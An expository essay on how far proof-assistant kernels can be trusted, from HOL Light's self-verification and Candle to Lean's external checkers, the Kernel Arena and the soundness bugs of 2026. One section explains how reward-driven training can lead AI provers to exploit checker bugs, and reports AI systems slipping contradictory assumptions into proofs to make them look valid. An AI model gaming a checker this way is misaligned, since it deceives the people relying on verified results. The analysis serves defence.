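Coq, ACL2 and Isabelle checked the proofs that the verified SAT checkers are correct, but these systems are also programs that may have bugs. Another program could check them, but it would need checking too. In practice, people end this regress by reading the checker's code, re-checking its proofs in another system, or proving the checker correct.

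Some practitioners see little need for any of these. They hold that theorem provers do have bugs, but that the bugs are unlikely to produce an apparent proof of a real result, and that mistakes in specifications are more likely. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, calls this the robust view in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), but he still wanted more assurance. He recalls that someone once announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, and the solution turned out to come from a bug in the prover.

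### Reading the kernel

HOL Light's kernel is the easiest to read, because it has only about 400 lines, which implement ten rules of inference, three axioms and two ways of making definitions. Thomas Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture, reports in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) that many computer scientists, logicians and mathematicians, including himself, have studied the code. He sees good reasons to believe that it does not contain a single bug.

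Other kernels are longer. Wiedijk's *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, a proposal to verify HOL Light's kernel, compares five of them. It also gives typical error rates of about two bugs per thousand lines for production software and 0.1 for software on NASA's space missions. Multiplying the line counts by these rates roughly estimates how many bugs readers would have to find.

| System | Lines in the kernel | Bugs at the production rate | Bugs at the NASA rate |
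|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 700 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| HOL4 | 6,000 | 12 | 0.6 |
| ProofPower | 7,000 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Coq | 14,000 | 28 | 1.4 |

A reader can understand every line of a kernel and still miss an error in the logic. Early versions of HOL, from which HOL Light descends, let users define a constant by a formula containing a type variable that did not appear in the constant's type. For example, let c mean "any two objects of type α are equal". Since c is a statement, its type does not contain α, but c is true if α is a type with one element and false if α is the type of truth values. The logic let users replace α with either type, so they could prove both c and its negation.

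HOL Light's code for replacing type variables is complicated. A variable in HOL consists of a name and a type, so x of type bool and x of type α are different variables. The function λx : bool. (x : α) therefore ignores its input and returns some fixed object. If a program replaces α with bool and does nothing else, the result is λx : bool. (x : bool), which returns its input. The first Automath checker could confuse the same two functions. HOL Light avoids this by renaming the bound variable. It attempts the replacement, raises an exception if two variables clash, chooses a new name and tries again. According to Harrison, almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems have involved renaming, and this code was one of his main practical worries.

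Checking the kernel's code, however carefully, does not check the programming language it is written in. OCaml, the dialect of ML in which Harrison wrote HOL Light, at the time let programs change the letters of a string in place, and HOL Light stores the names of constants as strings. Someone could prove the theorem T, HOL's name for "true", and then change the T to F, its name for "false".

### Re-checking proofs in another system

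HOL Light can record its proofs, and Steven Obua wrote software that lets Isabelle/HOL check them. Harrison considers the two systems unlikely to have the same implementation bugs, because they are organised quite differently even though their logics are similar. Several HOL systems can also exchange proofs in a common file format, OpenTheory.

Mark Adams wrote HOL Zero, a basic prover for the same logic, and took particular care that its parser and printer do not misrepresent formulas. Harrison used HOL Light to prove that a version of its own kernel is correct. Hales reports that this proof was automatically translated into both HOL Zero and HOL4, which accepted it.

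This agreement is better evidence about the systems' code than about their logic. HOL Light, HOL4 and HOL Zero implement essentially the same rules, so if a contradiction followed from those rules, all three would accept it. They might also share some coding errors. Programmers of several HOL systems have found renaming difficult, and Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separate programs tend to fail together on such difficult inputs.

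Dedukti can check proofs from systems with quite different logics. It implements a small calculus, to which users add the symbols and computation rules of the logic they want. Färber shows how to add implication:

- `prop` is a type whose members represent statements.
- `imp` takes two statements, x and y, and returns the statement "x implies y".
- `prf` takes a statement and returns the type of its proofs.
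- The rule `prf (imp x y) ↪ prf x → prf y` makes a proof of "x implies y" a function from proofs of x to proofs of y.

Researchers have encoded the logics of HOL, PVS and other systems in this way. Färber's checker, Kontroli, reimplements a subset of Dedukti's kernel in Rust and can check several proofs at once. It was faster than Dedukti on all five datasets he tried. Running both programs can expose a bug in either one, but not an error in the translation, because they read the same translated file.

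If the encoding mistakenly ended the rule with `prf x → prf x`, the function that returns its input would prove every implication. Both checkers would accept "0 = 0 implies 0 = 1". Applying this implication to a proof of 0 = 0 would just return that proof, so the mistake would not produce a contradiction, and someone would have to notice that the theorem is false.

A translation can also prove less than the original. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) gives an example from Metamath, where two different letters may stand for the same variable. The Metamath theorem "there is an x such that x = y" therefore includes the case "there is an x such that x = x". In most other systems, different letters are always different variables, so the translator has to produce two theorems. A theorem with five such letters could require 52, although people rarely write such theorems.

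Metamath also stores formulas as strings of symbols, which can be ambiguous without brackets. For example, if ⊥ means "false", the string ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ could mean ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥), which is provable, or (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which should not be. A system that confused them could prove the first, read it as the second, and combine it with the provable statement ⊥ → ⊥ to derive ⊥. The grammar of Metamath's main library requires brackets, but a translator that omitted them could introduce this ambiguity.

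Most errors in a translator make the second system reject a valid proof. To find the others, people have to compare the translated statement, axioms and computation rules with the originals. They need to check the encoding of a logic only once, but the translated statement for every theorem they care about.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its own consistency

Proving a checker correct would cover every proof it might ever receive, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what such a proof can establish. Let T be a consistent logic that can express ordinary arithmetic, such as HOL, and let Con(T) be the statement that T does not prove a falsehood. T can describe its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string that one can encode as a number, and checking it is a calculation. So for each statement A there is a statement Prov(A), meaning "T has a proof of A". Gödel showed how to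 construct a statement G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

In other words, G amounts to the claim that T does not prove G. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose T proves G. Then T can also confirm by calculation that this proof is valid, so T proves Prov(G).
2. T also proves G → ¬Prov(G), and hence ¬Prov(G). This contradicts step 1, so T would be inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(G), and therefore Con(T) → G.
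4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. By steps 1 and 2, it would then be inconsistent.

An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. A system of this strength that proved its own consistency would be inconsistent.

A checker that accepts every valid proof in the logic T and never accepts a proof of a falsehood exists only if T is consistent. T therefore cannot prove that its own checker has both properties, but it may be able to prove that the checker follows the rules. Wiedijk recommends aiming to prove that if the logic is consistent, the program will never accept a proof of a falsehood. The consistency assumption can be stated in a few lines, whereas the program has hundreds.

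### Harrison's two proofs

Harrison used HOL Light itself for the verification because he knew it best. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so he proved two closely related results instead. In ordinary HOL, he proved the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity. He then added a new axiom to HOL and proved the consistency of ordinary HOL, including infinity.

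Both proofs construct a model, which assigns a set to each type and an object to each expression. They show that every rule of inference derives only true statements from true statements. For example, one rule derives q from "p is equivalent to q" and p. In the model, the equivalence means that p and q have the same truth value, so if p is true, q is true. Since "false" is not true in the model, no sequence of these rules can prove it.

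The axiom of infinity provides a type with infinitely many members. Without it, the model can interpret the basic types as a set with one element and a set with two. A type of functions between finite sets is also finite, so every type in the model is finite, and ordinary HOL can prove that there is a set large enough to contain them all. With the axiom, the model needs an infinite set, the set of its subsets, the set of subsets of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that there is a set large enough to contain this whole sequence, so Harrison's extra axiom asserts that there is one.

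Harrison points out that ordinary set theory already proves that such a set exists, so the assumption should not worry most mathematicians, even though Hales calls it a large cardinal axiom. The proof for the logic without infinity is also useful. Bugs in variable renaming usually lead to a contradiction whether or not the logic includes infinity, so a proof about nearly the same code should reveal them.

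Harrison translated the code by hand into HOL definitions and left out the rules for making definitions. As Wiedijk notes, the verified version therefore could not check existing HOL proofs, though it still contained more than half of the kernel's code. Harrison also reported that his model of OCaml did not account for programs' ability to alter strings.

HOL Light might have accepted the correctness proof because of the very bug that the proof was supposed to exclude. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this proof, and adds that Isabelle/HOL can check it too. His first argument is reasonable for a proof that a person wrote step by step, but it would be weaker for one from an AI model that had tried many candidates until HOL Light accepted one. The check in Isabelle/HOL, and the later ones in HOL4 and HOL Zero, would then matter more.

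### Candle and the path to machine code

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions. They also replaced his hand translation with a tool that generates a kernel from definitions in HOL and proves that the kernel matches them. The kernel is a program in CakeML, a dialect of ML with an exact mathematical description and a verified compiler. CakeML programs cannot alter strings, which closes the gap in Harrison's model.

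In an LCF system, users' own programs run beside the kernel, so a correct kernel is not enough to rule out false theorems. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson 2022) describes Candle, a close copy of HOL Light built around the CakeML kernel. Abrahamsson and his colleagues proved that a user's program cannot obtain a false theorem, provided it does not construct theorems directly or write to an output channel reserved for the kernel. Candle checks users' code for both before running it. They then proved that the part of Candle that reads and runs commands is safe, and used the compiler's correctness theorem to extend the result to machine code.

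The final theorem guarantees that everything Candle prints on the reserved channel is a statement that follows by the rules of HOL from the definitions and axioms printed with it. The theorem cannot cover the ordinary display, because a user can tell Candle to print any text there, including text that looks like a theorem, so someone who reads only that display gets a weaker guarantee. The reserved channel's format is unambiguous but hard to read.

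Abrahamsson and Magnus Myreen added a fast evaluator to Candle's kernel and proved it correct, so people no longer have to read complicated code to trust this part of the trusted base. Abrahamsson says other proof assistants either compute slowly and safely or rely on insecure methods outside their trusted parts.

Users still have to trust HOL4, which checked all these proofs. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* also lists the mathematical model of the processor, memory and operating-system interface among the things users of its solver-proof checkers must trust, and the same must be true of Candle. Proving that Candle's theorems are true, and not only derivable, requires an assumption like Harrison's about large sets, because HOL4's logic is no stronger than Candle's.

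Abrahamsson also used the kernel in a separate checker for OpenTheory files and proved it correct down to machine code. This checker is closer to de Bruijn's idea than Candle is, because it reads a proof as data and never runs its author's programs.

### Separate checkers for Isabelle and Metamath

Isabelle's kernel is harder to verify because its developers optimised it for speed. It runs several threads at once, which has caused at least one soundness bug. Roßkopf and Nipkow (2022), in *A Formalization and Proof Checker for Isabelle’s Metalogic*, therefore verified a separate checker for its proof objects instead of the kernel itself. They formalised the rules of Isabelle's metalogic, the basic logic in which users define others, including HOL, and proved that any theorem the checker accepts follows from those rules.

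They did not try to prove the metalogic consistent, so Gödel's theorem was no obstacle. They also left out the mechanism for making definitions. The checker treats a theory as a list of symbols and axioms, so it can accept a result that depends on a faulty definition. The checker is also slow, and in 2022 it could handle only developments of moderate size. Because Isabelle checked the correctness proof, a sceptic also has to consider whether a bug in Isabelle's kernel could have affected the proof.

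Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero so that its whole checker could be verified as machine code. He objects to placing a small kernel inside a large program, because in a language such as C++ an error anywhere in the program can corrupt the kernel. His checker runs as a separate process and relies on the operating system to keep other programs out of its memory. It reads one file that states the axioms and theorems for people to inspect, and another that contains the proofs. It must handle any proof file safely, including one designed to attack it.

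Carneiro considered extending the correctness proof to the processor's circuits, but most manufacturers do not publish their designs, so he stopped at the machine instructions of ordinary x86-64 processors. By 2019 he had described these instructions formally but had not finished the correctness proof. The checker's simple design already made it fast enough to check more than 34,000 proofs from Metamath's main library in about a fifth of a second.

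### Why Coq and Lean are harder

Attempts to verify a checker for Coq began in the late 1990s, soon after Pollack's essay, when Bruno Barras formalised Coq's theory in Coq and extracted a working checker of a few hundred lines. Wiedijk says that nobody uses it in practice, and the real kernel was already more than ten thousand lines long. The MetaCoq project later produced a type checker much closer to Coq's kernel, with a proof in Coq that it follows a formal specification of the rules. The proof assumes normalisation, meaning that every computation on well-typed expressions ends.

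Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, one of Lean's separate checkers, in Lean itself so that he could prove theorems about its code. He aims to prove that whatever the program accepts follows from a formal definition of Lean's type theory. Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, counts Lean4Lean and MetaCoq among the projects that have not yet achieved for type theory what Candle achieved for HOL, although MetaCoq already has more than 200,000 lines.

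The main difficulty is conversion, the test of whether two types are equal after computation, which HOL Light's kernel does not need. Lennon-Bertrand separates three claims about a program that decides conversion: its "yes" answers are right, its "no" answers are right, and it always terminates. A wrong "no" or an endless computation can only prevent the checker from accepting a valid proof, but a wrong "yes" can make it accept an invalid one by treating unequal types as equal.

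Proving that "yes" answers are right requires type constructors to be injective. For functions, this means that if A → B is convertible with A′ → B′, then A is convertible with A′ and B with B′. If "number → number" were convertible with "number → truth value" even though numbers and truth values are different types, the function λx. x would have both types. Applying it to 0 should then give a truth value according to its second type, but the computed result would be the number 0. A kernel that computes while checking could no longer assume that computation preserves types.

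Injectivity needs a proof because two function types can be convertible through a long chain of other types, and the definition of conversion does not say that every type in the chain is a function type. Comparing the two ends is therefore not enough.

| Claim about the program | Properties of the type theory that are enough to prove it |
|---|---|
| Its "yes" answers are right | Type constructors are injective |
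| Its "no" answers are right | Type constructors are injective, and so are the constructors of terms |
| It always answers | Type constructors are injective, and normalisation holds |

Normalisation implies consistency, because computation would reduce any proof of "false" to a final form, and "false" has no proofs in final form. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system like Coq therefore cannot prove normalisation for its own full logic. Injectivity does not imply consistency, so the same obstacle does not arise. A system may therefore be able to prove the most important claim for the de Bruijn criterion, that its own checker's "yes" answers are right.

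Lennon-Bertrand proved all three claims in Coq for two programs. One of them, like the kernels of Coq and Lean, compares expressions without tracking their types. The proofs cover a much smaller type theory than Coq's, with functions, pairs, numbers and a single universe (a type whose members are types). Coq has many universes, which make it strong enough to prove normalisation for this smaller theory. Extending the result to a production kernel would require proving the same facts about a far larger set of rules, and proving that the kernel's optimisations respect those rules.

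### What a correctness proof leaves to trust

A sceptic could object that verifying a checker only shifts trust to something else. Anyone who believes Candle because of its correctness proof has to trust HOL4, whose kernel is several times as long as HOL Light's, and a specification that might be wrong.

HOL4's length matters less than this suggests. If Candle's specification is correct, Candle can derive a false statement only if HOL4 accepted an invalid proof of Candle's correctness. Bugs in HOL4 that did not affect that proof do no harm. When two unverified checkers examine each new proof, a generator can search for one that both wrongly accept. HOL4 checked the correctness proof before any generator submitted anything to Candle, so no later submission can exploit a bug in HOL4. Other systems can also re-check the correctness proof, as HOL4 and HOL Zero did for Harrison's.

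Errors in the specification are a more serious problem. Harrison's proof assumed that programs could not alter strings, but HOL Light ran in a language that let them do so, and the proof, though correct, did not rule out the attack. Verification had still narrowed the search for errors, because anyone looking for remaining ones could compare a short list of assumptions with the real system. Harrison found this gap himself, and CakeML closed it.

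The specification also has to be simpler than the program, or it is no easier to read. For this reason, Harrison compared his kernel with a model instead of a written list of rules. A formal rule for substitution needs nearly the same complicated conditions about variable names as the code, so whoever writes the rule could easily repeat the programmer's mistake. With a model, it is enough to show that substituting an expression for a variable gives the same result as assigning the expression's value to that variable.

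This advantage is smaller for Coq and Lean. MetaCoq and Lean4Lean compare a checker with formal rules for a large type theory, and people have to read those rules as carefully as they would read a kernel. By 2025, Lean's users still had no complete correctness proof for any of its checkers, so they depended on reading the code and running several different checkers.

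## Lean's separate checkers and the search for bugs by AI models (2022 to spring 2026)

Carneiro had proved an earlier version of Lean's logic consistent, assuming a slightly strengthened set theory, but his proof did not cover features added in Lean 4. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) concludes that developers can't avoid mistakes just by trying harder than their predecessors, and that a proof assistant needs a process to prevent or correct them. He names three: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Lean had no verified checker yet, so its users relied on the first two. They also had to prepare for AI models that might find and exploit a checker's mistakes.

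### From source text to export file

Addition in Lean follows the equation a + S(b) = S(a + b), as in the earlier proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Lean's library states it as a theorem, in roughly these words:

```
theorem add_succ (n m : Nat) : n + succ m = succ (n + m) := rfl
```

The front end reads this line first. It determines that `+` means addition of natural numbers, fills in everything the author left implicit, and runs any tactics. It then produces a declaration with a name, a statement and a proof term, or rejects the text if it makes no sense. However, a mistake in the front end could turn the author's words into a different statement, and the later stages would not detect the error.

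The kernel then computes what the proof term proves and compares that with the statement. Here the proof is `rfl`, Lean's version of refl, so the kernel computes both sides until they match. This check rejects invalid proofs, whichever tactic produced them. Lean then saves the accepted declaration in a compiled file.

To take a proof out of Lean, the user runs lean4export, which writes the declaration and everything it depends on to a text file. Each part of each expression has its own entry, and entries refer to each other by number. In the discussion that followed Breitner's announcement, *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), James Hanson mentioned that the export of this one-line theorem has 572 lines. They include the definitions of natural numbers, equality and addition.

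A separate checker reads the file and goes through the declarations in turn. According to ammkrn, it tests that each declaration's name is new, that its statement is a proper type with no stray variables, and that its proof term has that type. For a data type such as the natural numbers, the checker also tests the rules for defining functions by recursion. Finally, it prints the theorems the user asked for.

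Users do not have to trust the exporter, provided they read what the checker prints. If the exporter garbled the theorem, the checker would check and print the garbled version, and the user could see the difference. However, a hostile author might use lookalike characters to hide a changed definition, and a minimal checker does not protect against that.

An export file is safer than the author's source because a Lean source file can contain programs that run when Lean builds it. These programs can alter other files, change how Lean reads the statement, or add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. An LCF system relies on its programming language to keep the author's code away from the kernel, but Lean gives that code far more freedom. Compiled files are risky too, because Lean loads them into memory without validating them. An export file contains no program to run, so its author can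 attack the checker only through a bug in how the checker reads or checks data. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

### The axiom audit and Comparator

Lean's language reference describes four checks of increasing strictness and recommends choosing among them by how much the user trusts the proof's author. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. With all four checks, the user must still decide whether the formal statement means what it should.

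| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks in the editor | The kernel accepted this proof, given everything the file imports | That the imported libraries are complete and honest and add no false axioms |
| List of axioms | Finds unfinished proofs and extra axioms, including those in the libraries | That the libraries' authors are honest |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which exposes theorems that code added without a check | That the compiled files are well formed and no code has tampered with the statement or the computer |
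| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with the user's own copy | The user's copy, the isolation, Comparator itself, the kernel and Lean's logic |

The list of axioms should contain at most three standard entries. One makes equivalent statements equal, another lets users treat related objects as equal, and the third picks an element from any non-empty type. If an author writes `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the axiom `sorryAx` appears in the list. `Lean.trustCompiler` appears if the proof relies on the result of compiled code. Neither lean4checker nor Comparator can check such a proof, because they have no access to the compiler.

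The command that prints the list of axioms is part of Lean's user interface and may have bugs. Jason Rute (2025) therefore asked on the Lean community's forum for a separate tool that would trace the axioms itself and compare the submitted theorem with a reference copy.

Comparator does both. The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the other party supplies a solution file. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, the program then takes these steps:

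1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can change on the computer, and exports the result.
2. It confirms that the theorem and every definition its statement uses are the same in both exports. A solution that keeps the word "prime" but redefines it fails here.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted.
4. It sends the solution's declarations through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through a separate checker called nanoda.

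The user must not compile the solution beforehand, because its code could rewrite the challenge. With nanoda switched on, the user no longer has to assume that Lean's kernel is correct, only that at least one of the two checkers is.

Comparator is less reliable when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the challenge asks for a statement X, meant to be "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to X. A solver can define X as the Riemann Hypothesis and prove the equivalence in one step. This solution passes every test, so solutions to such challenges need a further check, possibly by a person.

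The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, wrote Comparator for the AIMO contests, in which AI models compete to solve olympiad problems. Reservoir's *lean eval*, a benchmark for AI provers, applies both Comparator and nanoda. Stricter checking takes longer. The company Axiom Math offers a faster tool that trusts the Lean environment, but the company's *verify proof* warns that a creative adversary can make invalid proofs pass the tool's check.

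### Nanoda and two arithmetic bugs

Chris Bailey, who publishes as ammkrn, wrote the checker nanoda in fewer than 5,000 lines of Rust. In January 2024, he announced on the Lean forum that it was up to date with Lean 4 (Bailey 2024). It checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about half the processor time the official kernel needs. Bailey says it is faster because it has only one job, which allows simpler data structures.

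Separate kernels are especially useful for checking arithmetic. Adding a million by repeatedly applying the successor function would take a million steps, so kernels use fast routines to calculate with ordinary numerals. Each routine must give exactly the same results as the definition it replaces, and unusual cases are easy to get wrong.

In January 2021 Carneiro and Himmel (2021) discussed a contradiction of this kind in an early version of Lean 4. Lean defines the remainder of n divided by 0 as n, so 1 mod 0 = 1 was a theorem. The fast routine returned 0, so the kernel also accepted `rfl` as a proof that 1 mod 0 = 0. Together these give 1 = 0. Because the fault was in the computation, Lean listed no axioms for the result, and the axiom audit could not have exposed the problem. A checker that computed the remainder by following the definition would have rejected the proof.

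Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project in 2013, reports that the official kernel had another arithmetic bug in 2022 and that nanoda did not have it. Supporters of separate checkers hope for such results, but his account is the only evidence for this comparison. Bailey announced support for Lean 4 only in 2024, so nanoda may not have been able to read the faulty proof when the bug was found.

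### The Lean Kernel Arena

Joachim Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to test checkers against each other. It gives each one the same export files, some with valid proofs and some with invalid ones. Five checkers took part in February, and by March there were seven checkers and 133 tests. The results from late November 2026 cover 36 entries and 277 tests, of which 97 are invalid proofs, 150 are valid, and 30 have no agreed answer. The entries include programs in Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and assembly language. The fastest checks the 5.9-gigabyte Mathlib file in about a minute of processor time, while the official kernel takes 34 minutes.

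Of the 36 entries, 27 accept none of the invalid proofs, although some of them decline some of the tests. The official kernel is right on all 247 tests that have an agreed answer. Nanoda also accepts no invalid proof, but the Arena counts any of its failures as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would look like a correct answer. Some of the tests come from bugs that people had already found, so a perfect score is better evidence about known bugs than about undiscovered ones.

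One test checks for a bug that nanoda once had. When a file supplied the recursion rules for a data type, nanoda should have derived the correct rules and compared the supplied ones with them. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, it compared the supplied rules with themselves, so they always matched, and a file with a false rule could prove a contradiction. Bailey fixed the bug, and the arena runs the same test on every later checker.

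Six entries, written in five different languages, accept the same invalid proof, which concerns the recursion rules for a complicated kind of data type. Some of the entries are variants of the same program, and others may have borrowed ideas or code, which could explain the shared error. But Eckhardt and Lee's model also predicts shared errors when one part of a problem is hard for everybody.

There are fewer independent designs than entries. Carneiro based lean4lean directly on the official C++ code, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two probably share some bugs. Sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*.

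Even developers who write a checker from scratch have little to work from except the official kernel. Breitner acknowledged in February that it was unclear what an external checker should do, and whether it had to imitate every odd case in the official kernel. For example, nanoda at first accepted "theorems" that were not statements. Nobody could prove a falsehood this way, but the official kernel rejected them, so Bailey changed nanoda to match. Agreement on such details is convenient for users, but if developers settle every disagreement by copying the official kernel, they will copy its mistakes too. Checkers can still differ on the 30 tests that have no agreed answer, and they disagree on many of them.

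### A generator that earns a reward for acceptance

A buggy tactic or a tired mathematician has no reason to produce exactly the invalid step that a particular checker misses.

Training can remove this protection. AI companies improve a model's proofs by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that are rewarded. If the reward depends on a checker's acceptance, an invalid proof that the checker wrongly accepts gets the same reward as a valid one.

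Suppose honest work produces an accepted proof one time in ten, whereas a trick that exploits a bug always succeeds. At first the model uses the trick in one attempt out of 10,000. If each round of training multiplies the use of each method in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of trick attempts to honest ones grows tenfold every round. The trick accounts for about half of all attempts after four rounds and 99% after six. Real training is less regular but also favors the trick, most strongly on problems too hard for the model and on false statements, where only the trick is rewarded.

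A misleading proof can pass the kernel even when the kernel has no bug. In December 2025, Rute (2025) described AI systems exploiting quirks of Lean to make an unsound proof look believable. The possibilities ranged from a true soundness bug to contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem. If a file first assumes a number that is both greater and less than zero, any theorem follows, and the kernel correctly accepts the result. Rute's impression was that such cases had been rare so far, but he gave no count, and a successful trick is easy to miss.

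Comparator catches the contradictory assumptions because they change the statement. Soundness bugs are harder to deal with, but developers can keep one checker out of training and run it only on finished proofs. The model then gets no reward for passing that checker, so training does not select for proofs that exploit its bugs. A trick learned from one kernel may still work on another that shares its design.

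### Claude Opus 4.6 and the search for proofs of False

In March 2026 Stérin reported using Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to look for soundness bugs in several proof checkers by searching for proofs of False, the statement that should have no proof. Experts supplied hints about where to look, and the search took about 72 hours.

| System | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq (formerly Coq) | 7 |
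| Nanoda | 2 |
| Lean4lean | 1 |
| Official Lean kernel | 0 |

Anyone can verify the successes without trusting the model, by running the checker on each proof of False. The experts' hints do not weaken this evidence.

The counts can't be used to rank the systems, because the hints were not equally useful. A good hint can direct a search to one risky feature among dozens and save most of the work. Even if Rocq and the official Lean kernel had the same number of bugs, better hints for Rocq alone could lead to seven proofs for Rocq and none for the Lean kernel. A fair comparison would need equally useful hints, equal time on each system and several runs.

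Finding no bugs in the official kernel is also weaker evidence than the other figures. Even if all 72 hours had gone to that kernel, a search that finds bugs at random, on average one a day, would find none in three days about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). So the result makes a much higher rate unlikely, but it does not rule out bugs that take a week to find. People found soundness bugs in the official kernel that July.

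Nanoda and lean4lean both had bugs that the search did not find in the official kernel. Adding a checker is therefore safe only if the user requires every checker to accept a proof. A user who trusted a proof after any one checker accepted it would be worse off with three checkers than with one.

### De Moura's argument for several kernels

That same month de Moura published *Who Watches the Provers?*, in which he argued that a cheat would need the same bug in every kernel. One rejection is enough to stop a false theorem, so no kernel has to be perfect. The cheat can influence a kernel only through the data in the export file. A memory error in C++ code will usually have no counterpart in Rust, and a mistake in how one program stores intermediate results does not affect a program that stores them differently.

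The user can also choose the checkers after the cheat has committed to a file, including checkers that did not exist when the cheat made it. So a cheat who wants a theorem to stand for years has to get past every checker that people write in the meantime. A talk published by Lean in June 2026 stressed that anyone can build a kernel and submit it to the Arena, and that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs. Developers can therefore learn from a failed attack what to repair.

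This is a good argument against a cheat who has found one bug. Stérin's results are consistent with it, since he counted proofs for each system separately and did not report one that got past them all. But an invalid proof doesn't need "the same bug" in every checker. It can exploit a different bug in each, as the false Collatz disproof did in July 2026. ammkrn states the condition more exactly with a Venn diagram in which each checker is a circle, and the user trusts that the region common to all the circles contains no soundness problem.

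A cheat who can run every kernel privately can search for such a proof. Public source code makes the search easier, although it also lets defenders find the bugs first. Choosing a checker later helps the user only if the new checker is really different. If its developer learned the rules from the official kernel's code, the new checker may repeat any mistake in those rules.

Lean users increasingly followed the advice to run more than one kernel. Lean's reference manual first described Comparator with only the official kernel as the "gold standard". A later edition uses that term for Comparator together with external checkers.

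### Bugs outside the proofs

Adding kernels does not help if the proof is valid but covers less than people assume. An example from April 2026 is lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) tested the verified program by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI model running the tests, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions.

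It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which the agents had proved nothing about. That code did not check the size an archive listed for its contents, so a 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum came to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, which could overwrite other memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

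Nanoda, a Rust program, can check the theorem about lean-zip without using Lean's runtime. Accepting the theorem would be correct for Nanoda and every other kernel, because it is about the compression functions as Lean's logic defines them. Whether the compiled program behaves the same way also depends on the compiler and the runtime. Gopinathan's conclusion that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct is therefore true of claims about how a compiled program behaves, but too broad for proofs in general.

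The theorem also leaves out properties that a user might expect. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Fuzzing runs the whole program, so it can find faults that nobody thought to rule out in a theorem, but even 105 million runs test only a tiny fraction of the files that the proof covers.

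## The false Collatz disproof of July 2026 and other bugs of that summer

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, still open after nearly a century, is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 leads to 1 from every positive whole number. Kumar, who had helped build the verified kernel behind Candle, produced his disproof with AI assistance. It had no unfinished steps and no extra axioms. The proof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly old version of nanoda, the separate checker written in Rust.

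### From the repository to the repair

Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the overflow in Lean's runtime that April, worked out what was wrong. On 28 July he reduced Kumar's files to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, published on 1 August, that the developers had a fix ready one hour after the report. Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and the corrected version of Lean is dated 28 July.

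Without an up-to-date external checker, the invalid proof would have passed every check that Lean's reference manual recommends. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), an advisory to a security mailing list, describes a proof of 0 = 1 that passed with the kernel's checking at its strictest. Its list of axioms was empty, and the tool that rechecks stored proofs with the kernel also accepted it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug also let invalid proofs past Comparator, which isolates the author's code but relies on the official kernel by default.

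Brossard treats the bug as a security hole, because a project could import a malicious library and inherit its false theorems. He recommends checking existing proofs again with a repaired kernel. This is easy if the proofs have been stored, as it was for the Landau translation in 1977. (His advisory of 2 August wrongly told readers that no stable release contained the fix.)

### What each checker failed to test

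The bug in Lean's official kernel involved nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values. It is nested if its definition uses the new type inside another inductive type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. In this example, the kernel makes a temporary copy of the list type, specialised to trees, and checks the copy.

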